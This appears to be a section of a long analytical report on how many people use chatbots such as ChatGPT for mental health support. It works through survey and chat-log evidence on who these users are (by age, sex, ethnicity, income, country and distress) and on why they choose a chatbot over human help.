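In August 2026 McBain and colleagues published a test, summarised by epocrates, of how much the definition affects the estimate. They used software to score the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations, from a public collection called WildChat, under two definitions. The strict definition required an identifiable real person to be seeking help for a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations (about 1,300) met it. The broad definition included any mental health content, whoever it concerned, and 4.90% (about 30,400) met it, 23 times as many.

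The broad figure may be too high. When the team compared the software's results with human judgements of 370 conversations, they found that the software had wrongly flagged 5% of the unrelated ones. At that rate, false alarms across the whole collection would come to about 5% of all conversations, as many as the software flagged in total. The 370 may have included unusually difficult cases, in which case the true error rate is lower. The figure could also be too low, because WildChat contains only conversations that users chose to make public, and people may keep their most personal ones to themselves.

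Most chatbot logs come without separate information about the user's health. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) is an exception, as it compared participants' ChatGPT histories with their scores on a depression questionnaire. Mental health accounted for 5.7% of conversations among participants with more symptoms and 3.1% among the rest. Among people who had been active for at least six months, those with more symptoms also had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their conversations. A single percentage for all ChatGPT users averages over these differences between people and months.

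### From conversations to people

A log in which 2% of conversations are personal and a survey in which 20% of users report having such conversations can both be right about the same users. Suppose that 2% of all conversations are personal and that each user has 50 conversations a month. If personal conversations are spread evenly, the chance that a user has none that month is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. About 64% of users would therefore have at least one.

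Now suppose that 4% of users devote half their conversations to personal matters and everyone else devotes none. Personal conversations still make up 2% of the log, but they come from only 4% of users. Many patterns lie between these two. If a fifth of users devote a tenth of their conversations to personal matters, the share is again 2%, and almost all of that fifth will have at least one such conversation in the month.

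The results also depend on how much people use the chatbot. The table gives the share of users with at least one personal conversation in a month when 2% of all conversations are personal.

| Who has the personal conversations | 10 conversations a month | 25 a month | 50 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, in 2% of their conversations | 18% | 40% | 64% |
| One user in 5, in 10% of their conversations | 13% | 19% | 20% |
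| One user in 25, in half of their conversations | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Fifty conversations a month is probably too many for an average user. About 700 million weekly users sent the 2.5 billion daily messages, or about 25 messages per user each week and a little over 100 a month. If people send four messages in a typical conversation, they have about 27 conversations a month, so the middle column is the most realistic. The estimates in that column still range from 4% to 40%.

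If each user has 25 conversations a month and personal conversations are spread evenly among users, nearly every user would have at least one within a year. Credible surveys find a far smaller share. Either a minority of users account for most personal conversations, or many people have such conversations without thinking of them as mental health support, as Erickson-Schroth suspects. Both are probably partly true.

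One figure from Anthropic is weak evidence that affective conversations are spread evenly across users. In its 2025 sample, no type of affective conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, and Anthropic concludes that a small number of heavy users did not drive its results. It also warns that the figure doesn't rule out heavy users. Even heavy users would rarely appear twice if only a small share of conversations was sampled, and Anthropic doesn't give the sampling rate. At a rate of one in every hundred, for example, someone who had 20 affective conversations in the two weeks sampled would most likely not appear at all, and such users who did appear would do so 1.1 times on average.

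A few heavy users can account for a large share of the messages in a chat log. Moore and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and these contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. If users wrote half of them, each person sent about as many messages as the average ChatGPT user would in eight years. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so they are not typical even of heavy users.

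OpenAI and Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty about how many people use chatbots this way by publishing the share of their users who discuss mental health with a chatbot at least once in a given month. The 2025 Anthropic study included no user-level analysis. Until a company publishes that share, chat logs are better evidence of what people discuss than of how many people discuss mental health.

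### Is ChatGPT the largest provider of support?

Based on a single survey, Rousmaniere and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support in the United States. They recruited 499 respondents in February 2025 through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. According to *Large language models as mental health resources* (2026), the journal version of the study, 243 respondents (48.7%) had used a language model for psychological support in the past year.

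The result therefore describes only people who have a condition and already use AI. Others tend to omit these limits when they repeat the figure. Gizmodo, for example, wrote that about half of all adult users had used a chatbot for psychological support, apparently on the basis of this survey.

Rousmaniere and colleagues extrapolate from their sample to suggest that "potentially millions" of Americans with mental health conditions may already be turning to language models, though they say larger and more diverse studies are needed. Their estimate is plausible, and better surveys now support it. If KFF's 16% is right, more than 40 million American adults have used a chatbot this way, and very likely at least a few million of them had a mental health condition.

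The claim about the largest provider depends on a comparison, but Sentio's account of the survey gives no patient numbers for any other provider. It also compares language models as a group, including Claude and Gemini, with single organisations such as a hospital network or a therapy app. It would be fairer to compare ChatGPT with one organisation, or all chatbots with all therapists.

The comparison also depends on what counts as providing support. Counting people gives equal weight to someone who asked ChatGPT about a panic attack once and a patient who saw a therapist every week for a year. Among Sentio respondents who used models for support, 64% had done so for at least four months, so many were not one-time users, but this doesn't show how often they used them. ChatGPT may well be the largest provider by number of people reached, but nobody has shown that it is the largest by hours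 of support or by number of people it helps to recover.

Sentio trains therapists and offers low-fee counselling through a sister organisation, so it has a professional interest in the subject. In its account, Sentio hedges the claim with "may" and "potentially". The abstract of the journal version omits the claim and refers only to "substantial adoption".

### Forum posts and stated willingness

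A 2025 ranking in *Harvard Business Review* put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Marc Zao-Sanders compiled it from public discussion, "sourced primarily from Reddit forums". Belshaw points out in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* that this description came with no methodology.

Forum posts show what people find worth telling others about. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet and 20 ask for comfort after a breakup. If one in 1,000 of the first group and one in ten of the second post about it, a researcher will find one post about spreadsheets and two about breakups. Comfort will rank first, although 50 times as many people asked for spreadsheet help. The ChatGPT log doesn't depend on anyone deciding to post, and Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of its conversations. The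 forum ranking is good evidence that emotional use matters to some people, but not that it is what most people use chatbots for.

Polls about what people would do cause similar confusion. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed whether 30,994 internet users in 35 countries agreed that they would turn to a chatbot or similar AI service to discuss "a minor mental health challenge". On average, 60.6% agreed somewhat or strongly, with national figures ranging from 33.0% to 85.9%. The average gives every country equal weight, whatever its population, so it isn't the share of the world's internet users who agreed.

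The study measured willingness, as its title and text make clear, but Neuroscience News' *Why Millions Are Turning to ChatGPT for Mental Health* presented the result as behaviour. According to its summary, 61% of adults globally "are now comfortable using ChatGPT as a mental health counselor". The survey question asked about a minor problem and did not mention ChatGPT or a counsellor. "Now" is also wrong, because the fieldwork took place in July and August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The article also says that three-quarters of people would use a chatbot as a companion and a friend, but the survey asked about a companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks".

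More people are usually willing to use a chatbot for mental health support than have done so, because agreeing with a statement takes no effort. Even in the Sentio survey, whose respondents all used language models already, 61.1% said they would consider one for mental health support in future, while 48.7% had used one that way. A willing person may never have a problem they want to discuss, or may phone a friend when they do.

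Readers can also mistake trust in chatbots for use of them. In a survey that Euronews (2026) reported in June, around 38% said they trusted AI platforms more than mental health professionals. Most of the AI users in the survey were dissatisfied with the answers they got.

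## Which people use them

In most studies, people who use chatbots for their mental health are younger and more distressed than people who don't. Most also find higher use among ethnic minorities, although the groups with higher use differ between studies. Findings on sex and income conflict, partly because researchers recruited such different samples. Users also seem more likely than other people to have seen a professional. This doesn't rule out poor access to care as a reason for using chatbots, because distress leads people to both chatbots and clinicians, and users can have had more care than average and still lack the care they need.

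### Age

KFF found that 28% of American adults under 30 had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over. According to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, the poll surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults online and by telephone, in English and Spanish, which makes this good evidence.

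*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper decline in a November 2025 survey of 4,641 members of an opt-in panel in the United States and six European countries.

| Age | Respondents | Had used a chatbot for emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 187 | 58% |
| 25–34 | 646 | 63% |
| 35–44 | 829 | 45% |
| 45–54 | 946 | 26% |
| 55–64 | 941 | 14% |
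| 65 and over | 1,068 | 7% |

The percentages are probably too high for the general population, but use was also lower among older people in a very different sample. Among the German psychotherapy patients whom Diel and colleagues studied, 46% of those under 30 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, compared with 10% of those aged 60 and over.

Younger adults use AI more in general, which must partly explain why they use it more for mental health support. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 American adults and found that people aged 65 and over made up 7% of daily AI users and 22% of the rest. Younger adults are also more often distressed.

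Little is known about the older people who do use chatbots this way. Ueda's survey included no one over 49. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found only 71 users aged 65 and over across seven countries, and the German clinic had nine aged 60 and over. These samples can show that use is uncommon in old age, but they are too small to show whether older users are lonely, ill, bereaved or just keen on technology.

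### Two surveys of young Americans

Among adolescents, use rises with age. In RAND's first youth survey, conducted in February and March 2025, 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice. In McBain and colleagues' unweighted counts, users made up 27 of the 433 respondents aged 12 to 14 (6%), 53 of the 475 aged 15 to 17 (11%) and 32 of the 147 aged 18 to 21 (22%). Use did not differ to a statistically significant degree by sex, race, region, or parents' education or marital status, only by age, but with just 112 users in the sample, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

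The second survey, in November 2025, put the share at 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people. This time McBain and colleagues found that use differed by sex and by recent contact with a doctor, as well as by age. EMARKETER's *1 in 5 youths now use AI for mental health support* reports that in that survey, 25% of girls and young women had used a chatbot this way, as had 28% of respondents who had discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months.

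| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,058 | 1,009 |
| Response or completion rate | 49.8% | 58.4% |
| Had used AI for mental health advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Same, ages 18 to 21 | 22.2% | 24% |
| Adjusted odds ratio, ages 18–21 against 12–14 | 3.99 (1.90 to 8.34) | 3.65 (1.98 to 6.74) |
| Adjusted odds ratio, female against male | No significant difference | 2.10 (1.36 to 3.23) |
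| Adjusted odds ratio, recent talk with a physician against none | Not analysed | 1.89 (1.18 to 3.03) |
| Feelings named in the question | Sad, angry, nervous | Sad, angry, nervous, stressed |
| Products given as examples | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI | The same, plus Character.AI and Meta AI |

The second survey's question added "stressed" to the three feelings named in the first, according to RAND's announcement, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Psychiatric News Alert's *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) lists the same four feelings.

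Adding "stressed" to the list can only have raised the result, because anyone who would say yes to the shorter list should also say yes to the longer one. If one in ten users in November had turned to a chatbot when stressed but never when sad, angry or nervous, the comparable figure would be 17.3%, and the rise would be 4.2 points instead of 6.1. For the added word to explain the whole rise, nearly a third of the users would have to be in this group. That seems unlikely, because a student who asks ChatGPT for help while stressed about an exam is probably nervous too.

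Other changes may have raised the figure. The first survey asked about "generative AI", which it defined, while the second asked about chatbots, a word a 12-year-old is more likely to know. The added examples could have reminded some respondents of conversations with invented characters. The first survey also drew on two panels and the second on one.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about three points either way before accounting for weighting. Use among young Americans therefore very probably grew, but by less than the "more than 40%" that RAND announced. It also grew in less time than most accounts suggest. The surveys were only eight or nine months apart, although RAND describes them as a year apart and AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) dates the first to 2024.

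Most of the growth seems to have come from younger teenagers. Those aged 18 to 21 made up 37% of the first weighted sample and 40% of the second, and their rate of use barely changed. To produce the overall rise, use among those under 18 must have roughly doubled, from about 8% to about 16%. This calculation is uncertain because the first estimate for the older group came from only 147 people.

English students reported much lower use at about the time of the first RAND survey. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers given by 24,132 students, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, between February and May 2025. Only 2.7% had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. Age explains some of the gap. The average student was 14, so the fairer American comparison is the 8% figure for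 under-18s. The format of the question probably explains more. It listed AI among places to get support, alongside informational websites and specialist services, so students may not have counted casual conversations.

### Sex

RAND's second survey implies that about 13% of boys and young men had used a chatbot for mental health advice, roughly half the rate for girls and young women. In Diel and colleagues' study of German patients, 34% of the women and 19% of the men had used one, a similar gap (odds ratio 2.18).

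For *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Stade and colleagues surveyed a sample of American adults that matched the population by age, sex and race. They found that 24% had used a language model for mental health, and that these users were more likely than other respondents to be male.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues found no overall difference between men and women, but that result is hard to interpret because they set quotas for gender, and the users in every country included almost equal numbers of men and women. Their American sample had 92 men and 92 women among the users, and 112 men and 285 women among the non-users. A larger share of the men than of the women were therefore users, a difference in the same direction as Stade's result.

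To count as users in these surveys, people must use chatbots and bring up their mental health with one. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the Usage and Utility of LLMs in the US General Public* found that men were more likely than women to have used a language model, and men made up 61.5% of the daily AI users in the survey of 20,847 adults. Women may be more likely to bring up their mental health with a chatbot, since they are more likely to seek other kinds of help. *Prevalence of Mild to Moderate Mental Illness, Correlates of Treatment Patterns* (Forman-Hoffman, Flom and colleagues, 2025) found that American women with mild to moderate mental illness were more likely than men with it to have had treatment.

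Whether men or women appear more likely to discuss their mental health with a chatbot can depend on how many of each use chatbots at all. Suppose that 25% of men who use chatbots, and 35% of women who do, have discussed their mental health with one. If 60% of men and 45% of women use chatbots, then 15% of all men and 16% of all women have discussed their mental health with one. In a panel that over-represents keen users of technology, 80% of men and 50% of women might use chatbots. The figures would then be 20% of all men and 17.5% of all women, even though the rates among chatbot users are unchanged.

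Stade and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many such people. After adjusting conservatively for this, they estimated that 13 to 17 million American adults, about 5% to 6%, use general-purpose models for mental health. KFF's 16% is therefore much stronger evidence of national use than the 24%. The surplus of men may also partly reflect who joined the panel.

Recruitment can also produce a surplus of women. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) surveyed 354 users, of whom 59.6% were women. But women may be more willing to answer a survey about emotional support, and without non-users for comparison, the figure doesn't show which sex uses chatbots more. The German clinic's figure of 81% women among users calls for the same caution, because women also made up 65% of the non-users. The clinic's rates of use, 34% among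 women and 19% among men, are more informative because they compare people who had all come to the same clinic.

On current evidence, girls and young women in the United States seem to use chatbots for mental health more than boys and young men do. Among adults, it is unclear whether women or men use them more.

### Race and ethnicity

Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than white adults to have asked AI for mental health advice in KFF's poll, and Stade and colleagues also found more Black people among users. In England, Okechukwu and colleagues found higher use among students in every ethnic minority group, with the largest difference, an adjusted odds ratio of 3.27, for both Asian students and those in the "other" category. They adjusted for school stage, food insecurity and distress, so differences in age or poverty are unlikely to explain the higher use. Pew Research Center found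 that English-speaking Asian adults were among the Americans most likely to use chatbots for health, though its measure covers eight health purposes.

RAND's surveys are the main exception. The first found no significant difference by race in whether young people had used AI for mental health advice, and McBain and colleagues report none for the second. Among those in the second survey who had used a chatbot for advice, however, Black respondents had 5.45 times the odds of white respondents of seeking it at least monthly. AJMC reported this as "more than 5 times as likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 40% of white users sought advice at least monthly, an odds ratio of 5.45 would mean that 78% of Black users did, about twice the share. The confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 20.66, so in this example the share of Black users could be as low as 49%.

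Over 90% of users in both surveys rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, but in the first survey, Black users' odds of saying so were only 0.15 times those of white users.

McBain's team suggests that Black youths may have less access to professionals, or find clinicians less responsive to their needs. Using national data, Forman-Hoffman and colleagues found that Black, Asian and Hispanic adults with mild to moderate mental illness were less likely than white adults to have had treatment. This supports the access explanation only indirectly, because nobody has shown that the people who go untreated are the ones who turn to chatbots.

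### Income and education

Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked respondents to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social standing. Of those on the bottom three rungs, 17% had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 26% on the middle four and 45% on the top three. Use also rose with education, from 19% of people whose education ended with high school to 48% of those with a master's degree.

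The paper calls socioeconomic status the strongest predictor, but that result comes from a model of how much users trust chatbots, how much benefit they see in them and how inclined they are to use them. The model leaves out non-users, so it does not show whether status predicts who uses chatbots. The comparison between users and non-users does not adjust for age or country, so part of the link between status and use may arise because many high-status respondents were young or British. Careless answers could also contribute, since someone who picks the top of every scale would be recorded as a satisfied, high-status user. Attention checks should have removed some of these people.

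Other studies find more use among people in difficulty. English students who often went without enough food had 1.87 times the odds of using a chatbot for support than other students, even after adjusting for distress. In KFF's poll, uninsured American adults also reported more use than insured adults. Among the German patients, users were more likely than non-users to have a university degree (29% against 22%) but also to be unemployed (21% against 14%). In RAND's first survey, use did not differ significantly by parents' education.

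These results, like those on sex, probably reflect two separate steps: using chatbots at all, and then using them for mental health support. Rethink Priorities found that better-off and better-educated people are more likely to use chatbots for any purpose. Hardship, however, gives people more problems to discuss and fewer other sources of support. A graduate who has lost their job has reason to take both steps. As chatbots spread to people on low incomes, the first step should matter less, and the gap in favour of the better-off may narrow or reverse.

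### Country

The seven-country study found enormous differences in use between countries.

| Country | Respondents | Had used a chatbot for emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 312 | 59.0% |
| Spain | 408 | 49.0% |
| United States | 585 | 31.5% |
| Italy | 678 | 29.2% |
| Germany | 782 | 24.6% |
| Netherlands | 936 | 20.8% |
| France | 940 | 20.2% |

These figures are a poor guide to which countries use chatbots most. Each country's sample has between 184 and 200 users, while the number of non-users varies from 128 to 750. The researchers aimed for 200 people per country, and the panel company apparently kept recruiting until it had about that many users. A rate calculated this way can be sound only if non-users could join as easily as users throughout recruitment.

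The samples also differ greatly in age. People aged 25 to 34, the heaviest users, made up 45% of the British respondents and 12% of the French. Without that age group, the British rate falls to 39% and the French to 16%, which narrows the gap from 39 points to 23. Age differences among the remaining respondents may explain some of the gap that is left.

Some respondents may also have said yes to the screening question with little basis, which casts some doubt on who was counted as a user. When the researchers invited users to share their latest request for emotional support, 731 did, but only 36.5% of the messages concerned wellbeing or relationships. Many of the rest were about productivity, general knowledge or physical health, and others were filler.

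The study is more convincing on attitudes. British and American users trusted chatbots more and saw more benefit in them than users in continental Europe did, and the difference remained after adjustment for age, education, status, religion and marital status. However, country explained only 4% to 6% of the remaining variation in attitudes. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest several reasons for British enthusiasm but did not test them, including long waits for free National Health Service care, stigma, and chatbots that work better in English.

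Poorer countries are almost absent from this evidence. Amat-Lefort and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply in places with different norms about disclosure and mental health. The 35-country study by Yankouskaya and colleagues covered a wider range of countries, but measured only willingness, not actual use. This gap is serious because the access view should apply most strongly where psychiatrists are very scarce.

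### Distress

Distress predicts use more consistently than any characteristic except age. Chatbot users in Stade's study had poorer mental health and quality of life than non-users. Among English students, the odds of use rose by 46% with each standard deviation increase on a scale of depression and anxiety. The odds were also higher for students who had ever self-harmed (odds ratio 1.39), were often lonely (1.58) or were trans or gender diverse (2.24).

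In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, Shoval and colleagues surveyed 584 adults who used generative AI and found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%. Rousmaniere and colleagues found almost the same share, 48.7%, among AI users who reported an ongoing mental health condition. Both studies included only people who use AI.

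Shoval's team also measured attachment style, a person's usual way of relating to people they are close to. Someone high in attachment anxiety worries about being rejected or abandoned and wants a lot of reassurance. Someone high in attachment avoidance dislikes depending on others or confiding in them. Both kinds of people might like chatbots, the first because a chatbot never leaves and the second because it isn't a person.

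The results supported neither expectation very well. Anxiously attached people used AI for support more, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for distress, so they may turn to AI because they feel worse rather than because of their attachment style. Avoidant people used it less than others who were equally distressed, perhaps because they dislike confiding even in a machine. This counts against the idea that chatbots mainly serve people who avoid human closeness, although people who aren't avoidant in close relationships can still be embarrassed to see a therapist.

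Among people ill enough to seek treatment, how ill they are makes little difference to whether they use chatbots. The German patients who used chatbots had an average of 1.97 diagnoses, compared with 1.85 for the others. Patients with anxiety disorders were more likely to use chatbots, even after adjustment for age. Patients with eating disorders were also more likely to use them, and those with somatoform disorders, in which distress centres on physical symptoms, were less likely to, but both differences shrank after adjustment for age.

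Evidence is much thinner on severe mental illness, a group that includes the patients Frances and other clinicians fear chatbots will harm most. The German clinic focuses on depression, anxiety, trauma, eating disorders and somatoform disorders, so its data can't show how many people with psychosis or bipolar disorder use chatbots. RAND didn't ask about diagnoses. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) set out to study people with serious problems, but its survey admitted only chatbot users. They qualified if they had recent suicidal thoughts or inpatient care, or symptoms of any diagnosed condition, which could include mild anxiety.

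### Do users lack care or already have it?

In several samples, most users have had professional care, but the figures depend heavily on the period the question covers. In the Sentio survey, 87% of users had been in therapy with a human at some point in their lives. In the users-only sample of 354, 61.0% had received mental health care at some point, but only 18.6% were receiving it at the time. Among the English students who used chatbots for support, 46.1% had used formal services in the past year.

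RAND's second survey allows a better comparison because it includes non-users. Among young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health, 28% had used a chatbot, compared with roughly 17% of the rest. But most chatbot users had probably not spoken with a physician recently. RAND reports that 19.8% of young people had received counselling from a mental health professional. If about the same share had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, they would make up only around three in ten chatbot users.

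Distress could explain the link between seeing doctors and using chatbots, without either leading to the other. Shoval and colleagues showed that distress increases chatbot use, and *Mental health care utilization among middle-aged and older U.S. adults* found that people with depression or anxiety use more mental health care.

A made-up population of 1,000 people, 200 of them distressed, shows how this works. Half of the distressed people have seen a professional, and 40% have used a chatbot for support. Among the other 800, 10% have seen a professional and 10% have used a chatbot for support. Within each group, people who have seen a professional are exactly as likely to have used a chatbot as people who have not seen one.

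| | Chatbot users (160) | Non-users (840) |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed, has seen a professional | 40 (25%) | 60 (7%) |
| Distressed, has not | 40 (25%) | 60 (7%) |
| Not distressed, has seen a professional | 8 (5%) | 72 (9%) |
| Not distressed, has not | 72 (45%) | 648 (77%) |

In this population, 30% of chatbot users have seen a professional, compared with 16% of non-users. The odds ratio is 2.3, a little above the 1.89 that RAND found, even though chatbot use and care have no effect on each other here. Users are also more likely to be distressed and without care (25%, compared with 7% of non-users). The first comparison is consistent with the supplement view, and the second with the access view.

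People who have had care can also need more of it. Forman-Hoffman and colleagues analysed a 2021 national survey of American adults with mild to moderate mental illness. Of those who had received treatment in the past year, 23.6% felt they had an unmet need for treatment, compared with 17.3% of those who had received none. People who feel a strong need are the ones who seek treatment, and an appointment every few weeks may not be enough for them. The authors list Woebot Health as an affiliation, and the company has an interest in showing that existing care is insufficient, but the data come from a government survey that predates ChatGPT.

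Okechukwu and colleagues found the same combination among English students who used chatbots for support. Almost all (92.1%) had also had other support, such as from a friend, teacher, website or clinician, but 63.2% wanted more. This desire was stronger among those who were more depressed or anxious, had self-harmed or were often lonely.

Most students had used both chatbots and other support within the same year, and the researchers conclude that chatbots supplement other support rather than replace it. But a student who saw a school counsellor in October and replaced the counsellor with ChatGPT in January would also count as having used both, so the data don't rule out substitution. Of the 662 users, 52 (8%) had used only AI. The access view fits these users best, and they may be the hardest for schools and clinics to notice.

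Clinicians may also fail to notice users among their own patients. In RAND's second survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they asked chatbots for mental health advice. Those who had told someone had told a friend more often than a parent, teacher, physician or other trusted adult.

To learn whether a lack of care drives people to chatbots, researchers would have to compare equally distressed people with and without access to a professional. RAND's odds ratio doesn't provide this comparison, because McBain and colleagues adjusted for demographic and geographic differences but not for distress. The survey also covered contact with physicians in the past six months but chatbot use at any time, so some respondents may have talked to ChatGPT before they talked to a doctor.

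## Why people choose a chatbot

Users most often say they turn to a chatbot because it answers at once, at any hour. Cost, waiting lists and reluctance to talk to another person also matter to a large minority. The ranking of these reasons depends heavily on which answers researchers list in their surveys.

Obstacles such as fees, queues or the lack of a regular doctor keep people from human help they want. Attractions are features of the chatbot, such as the absence of judgement, that would still appeal to them if human help were free and prompt. According to the access view, obstacles explain most of this chatbot use.

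Constant availability can matter because care is slow to arrive or because people need support outside working hours. One British interviewee in *A Conditional Companion* needed support during a family conflict but faced a wait of four months or more, and "didn't have a person to speak to". Another said that even paying for therapy meant waiting about two weeks. Shorter queues would have helped both of them. But when someone wakes from a nightmare at 3 a.m., their therapist won't be working, even in a well-funded service, and they may not want to wake a friend. A survey that offers "always available" as a reason groups all three people together.

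### Cost, waiting and the lack of a doctor

The best national evidence on obstacles comes from a poll that KFF conducted in February and March 2026, mostly through the SSRS panel. In the previous year, 16% of American adults had used AI for their mental health, 29% for their physical health, and 32% for at least one of the two. KFF asked everyone in the 32%, a total of 458 people, about their reasons. Only about half of them had used AI for their mental health, so the answers also cover reasons for using it for physical health.

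Most of them (65%) said a major reason was getting quick or immediate information. Other major reasons were wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%) and feeling more comfortable looking up health topics privately (36%). Fewer said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider (19%), or that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment (18%). TechTarget reported that cost was a minor reason for another 27%, so it mattered at least somewhat to nearly half.

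Young and low-income users were much more likely to turn to AI because they had trouble getting or affording care. Among users under 30, 38% gave the lack of a provider or appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. For cost, the figures were 29% and 12%. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost and about a quarter had no regular provider. These figures cover all health questions. Such obstacles probably matter more for mental health, because young adults are also the heaviest users of AI for that purpose, but KFF didn't publish mental health users' reasons separately.

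KFF breaks down AI use by insurance status, but not people's reasons for using it. Among uninsured adults, 30% had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. This is what the access view predicts, but the poll found no such difference for physical health, where a lack of insurance should also push people towards a free substitute. Age may explain part of the contrast. Uninsured adults tend to be younger, and adults under 30 are 1.75 times as likely as adults in general to ask AI about their mental health, but only 1.24 times as likely to ask about their physical health.

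KFF separated mental from physical health in its questions about purposes and follow-up. About 11% of all adults had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, and the same share had used it for advice or coping skills. The share who had talked through personal concerns with it as if with a companion was 9%. About 7% had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional care, which is more than two-fifths of the 16%.

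Of those who had used AI for mental health, 42% (plus or minus eight points) said they later followed up with a mental health professional. For physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor. Among adults under 30, 16% had asked AI about their mental health and not followed up, which is more than half of those in that age group who had asked. KFF didn't ask why they hadn't followed up. Some may have been unable to afford an appointment, while others may have had a small question that the chatbot answered, or never wanted to see anyone.

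A Gallup poll on AI and health, which also covered health questions of all kinds, found both practical and personal reasons. According to PBS, roughly two in ten users cited reasons such as having no time for an appointment, having felt ignored or dismissed by a provider, or being too embarrassed to talk to a person. Cheaper care would not help people who are too embarrassed, and it would do little for those who have already paid for an appointment and felt dismissed.

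### What chatbots offer that people do not

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied about 5,400 posts and their comments from 11 Reddit forums. They found that people valued constant availability, anonymity, freedom from judgement and the chance to talk without burdening anyone. The researchers stress this last reason, which they think earlier work on access and empathy had neglected. One person didn't want to burden friends, found that silence made things worse, and turned to ChatGPT or Character.AI. Another found it easier to open up to a program because there were no real-life consequences.

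Some posts also described obstacles to getting professional help. One person saw a therapist only once every month or two and vented to a chatbot in between because they couldn't get an appointment straight away.

These forums are weak evidence of how many ChatGPT users value each feature. Four of the 11 are about companion products such as Replika and Character.AI, five are about religion or spirituality, and only one is about mental health. A Replika user who posts about the comfort of a chatbot that never judges may want something different from a person who asks ChatGPT how to word an apology.

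*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* measured how common similar themes were. It also began with Reddit posts, then used the findings to design a questionnaire for 202 American users with recent mental health problems. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%), followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53.0%). Fewer said that professional support was unaffordable (30.7%) or not available soon enough (29.2%). Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so isolation doesn't fully explain the result, and many chose not to burden someone they did trust.

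When asked for their most important reason, 49.0% of respondents gave one that concerned other people and 18.8% gave an obstacle to care. The list of options and the sample both favoured the first kind of reason, so the gap may not reflect users in general. The list had more options about other people than about access, as the researchers acknowledge. In addition, 71.3% of respondents were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, so most had already overcome the obstacles that keep others from getting care.

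Some reasons don't fit either category neatly. In the same survey, 27.7% thought their problem wasn't serious enough for professional help, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One person with this fear cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have had nobody to watch him if the caregiver went into hospital. Free, prompt care wouldn't have removed that fear. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* reports that young psychiatric outpatients in Hong Kong still fear judgement and burdening others, even though they already have a clinic to go to.

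Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked nearly 1,900 people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI chatbot or another participant. Neither option involved a fee or a wait, so these could not explain the choice. The best predictors were how much emotional support and how much judgement people expected from each partner. Those who chose the AI still expected slightly more emotional support from a human, but they thought the AI would judge them less, be more likely to keep what they said private and give better advice.

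This is good evidence that attractions can influence the choice by themselves. It doesn't show that the same people would avoid a friend or therapist, because the human available was a stranger. The experience could also be a happy one, and Shi and colleagues didn't select participants for distress.

People who say they like the privacy of a chatbot probably mean that nobody they know will find out, rather than that the company will keep their data safe. In KFF's poll, 77% of the public worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as did a similar majority of those who used AI for health. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice*, Australians who had experience of both AI and professionals preferred professionals for the privacy of their personal information. The American users in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*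 found chatbots less intimidating than professional care, but they underestimated or misunderstood what could happen to their data.

### Two groups of users in Belgium

Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed two groups of users between October 2025 and March 2026. The first group were students in a first-year applied psychology course at Thomas More University of Applied Sciences, who earned course credit for taking part. The 73 who had used a chatbot for mental health support answered the full questionnaire. They were just under 20 on average, and 63 were women.

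The second group was 276 members of the public who answered open calls for chatbot users and took part without pay. Their average age was 45. Of those who gave these details, nearly four in five were women and about two-thirds had a degree. Respondents in both groups could tick as many reasons as they liked.

| Reason for using a chatbot | Students (73) | General public (276) |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | 63.0% | 70.3% |
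| Easier to talk to than a real person | 46.6% | 38.0% |
| Anonymity | 32.9% | 25.7% |
| Already use it for everything | 28.8% | 38.4% |
| Offers good support | 24.7% | 51.8% |
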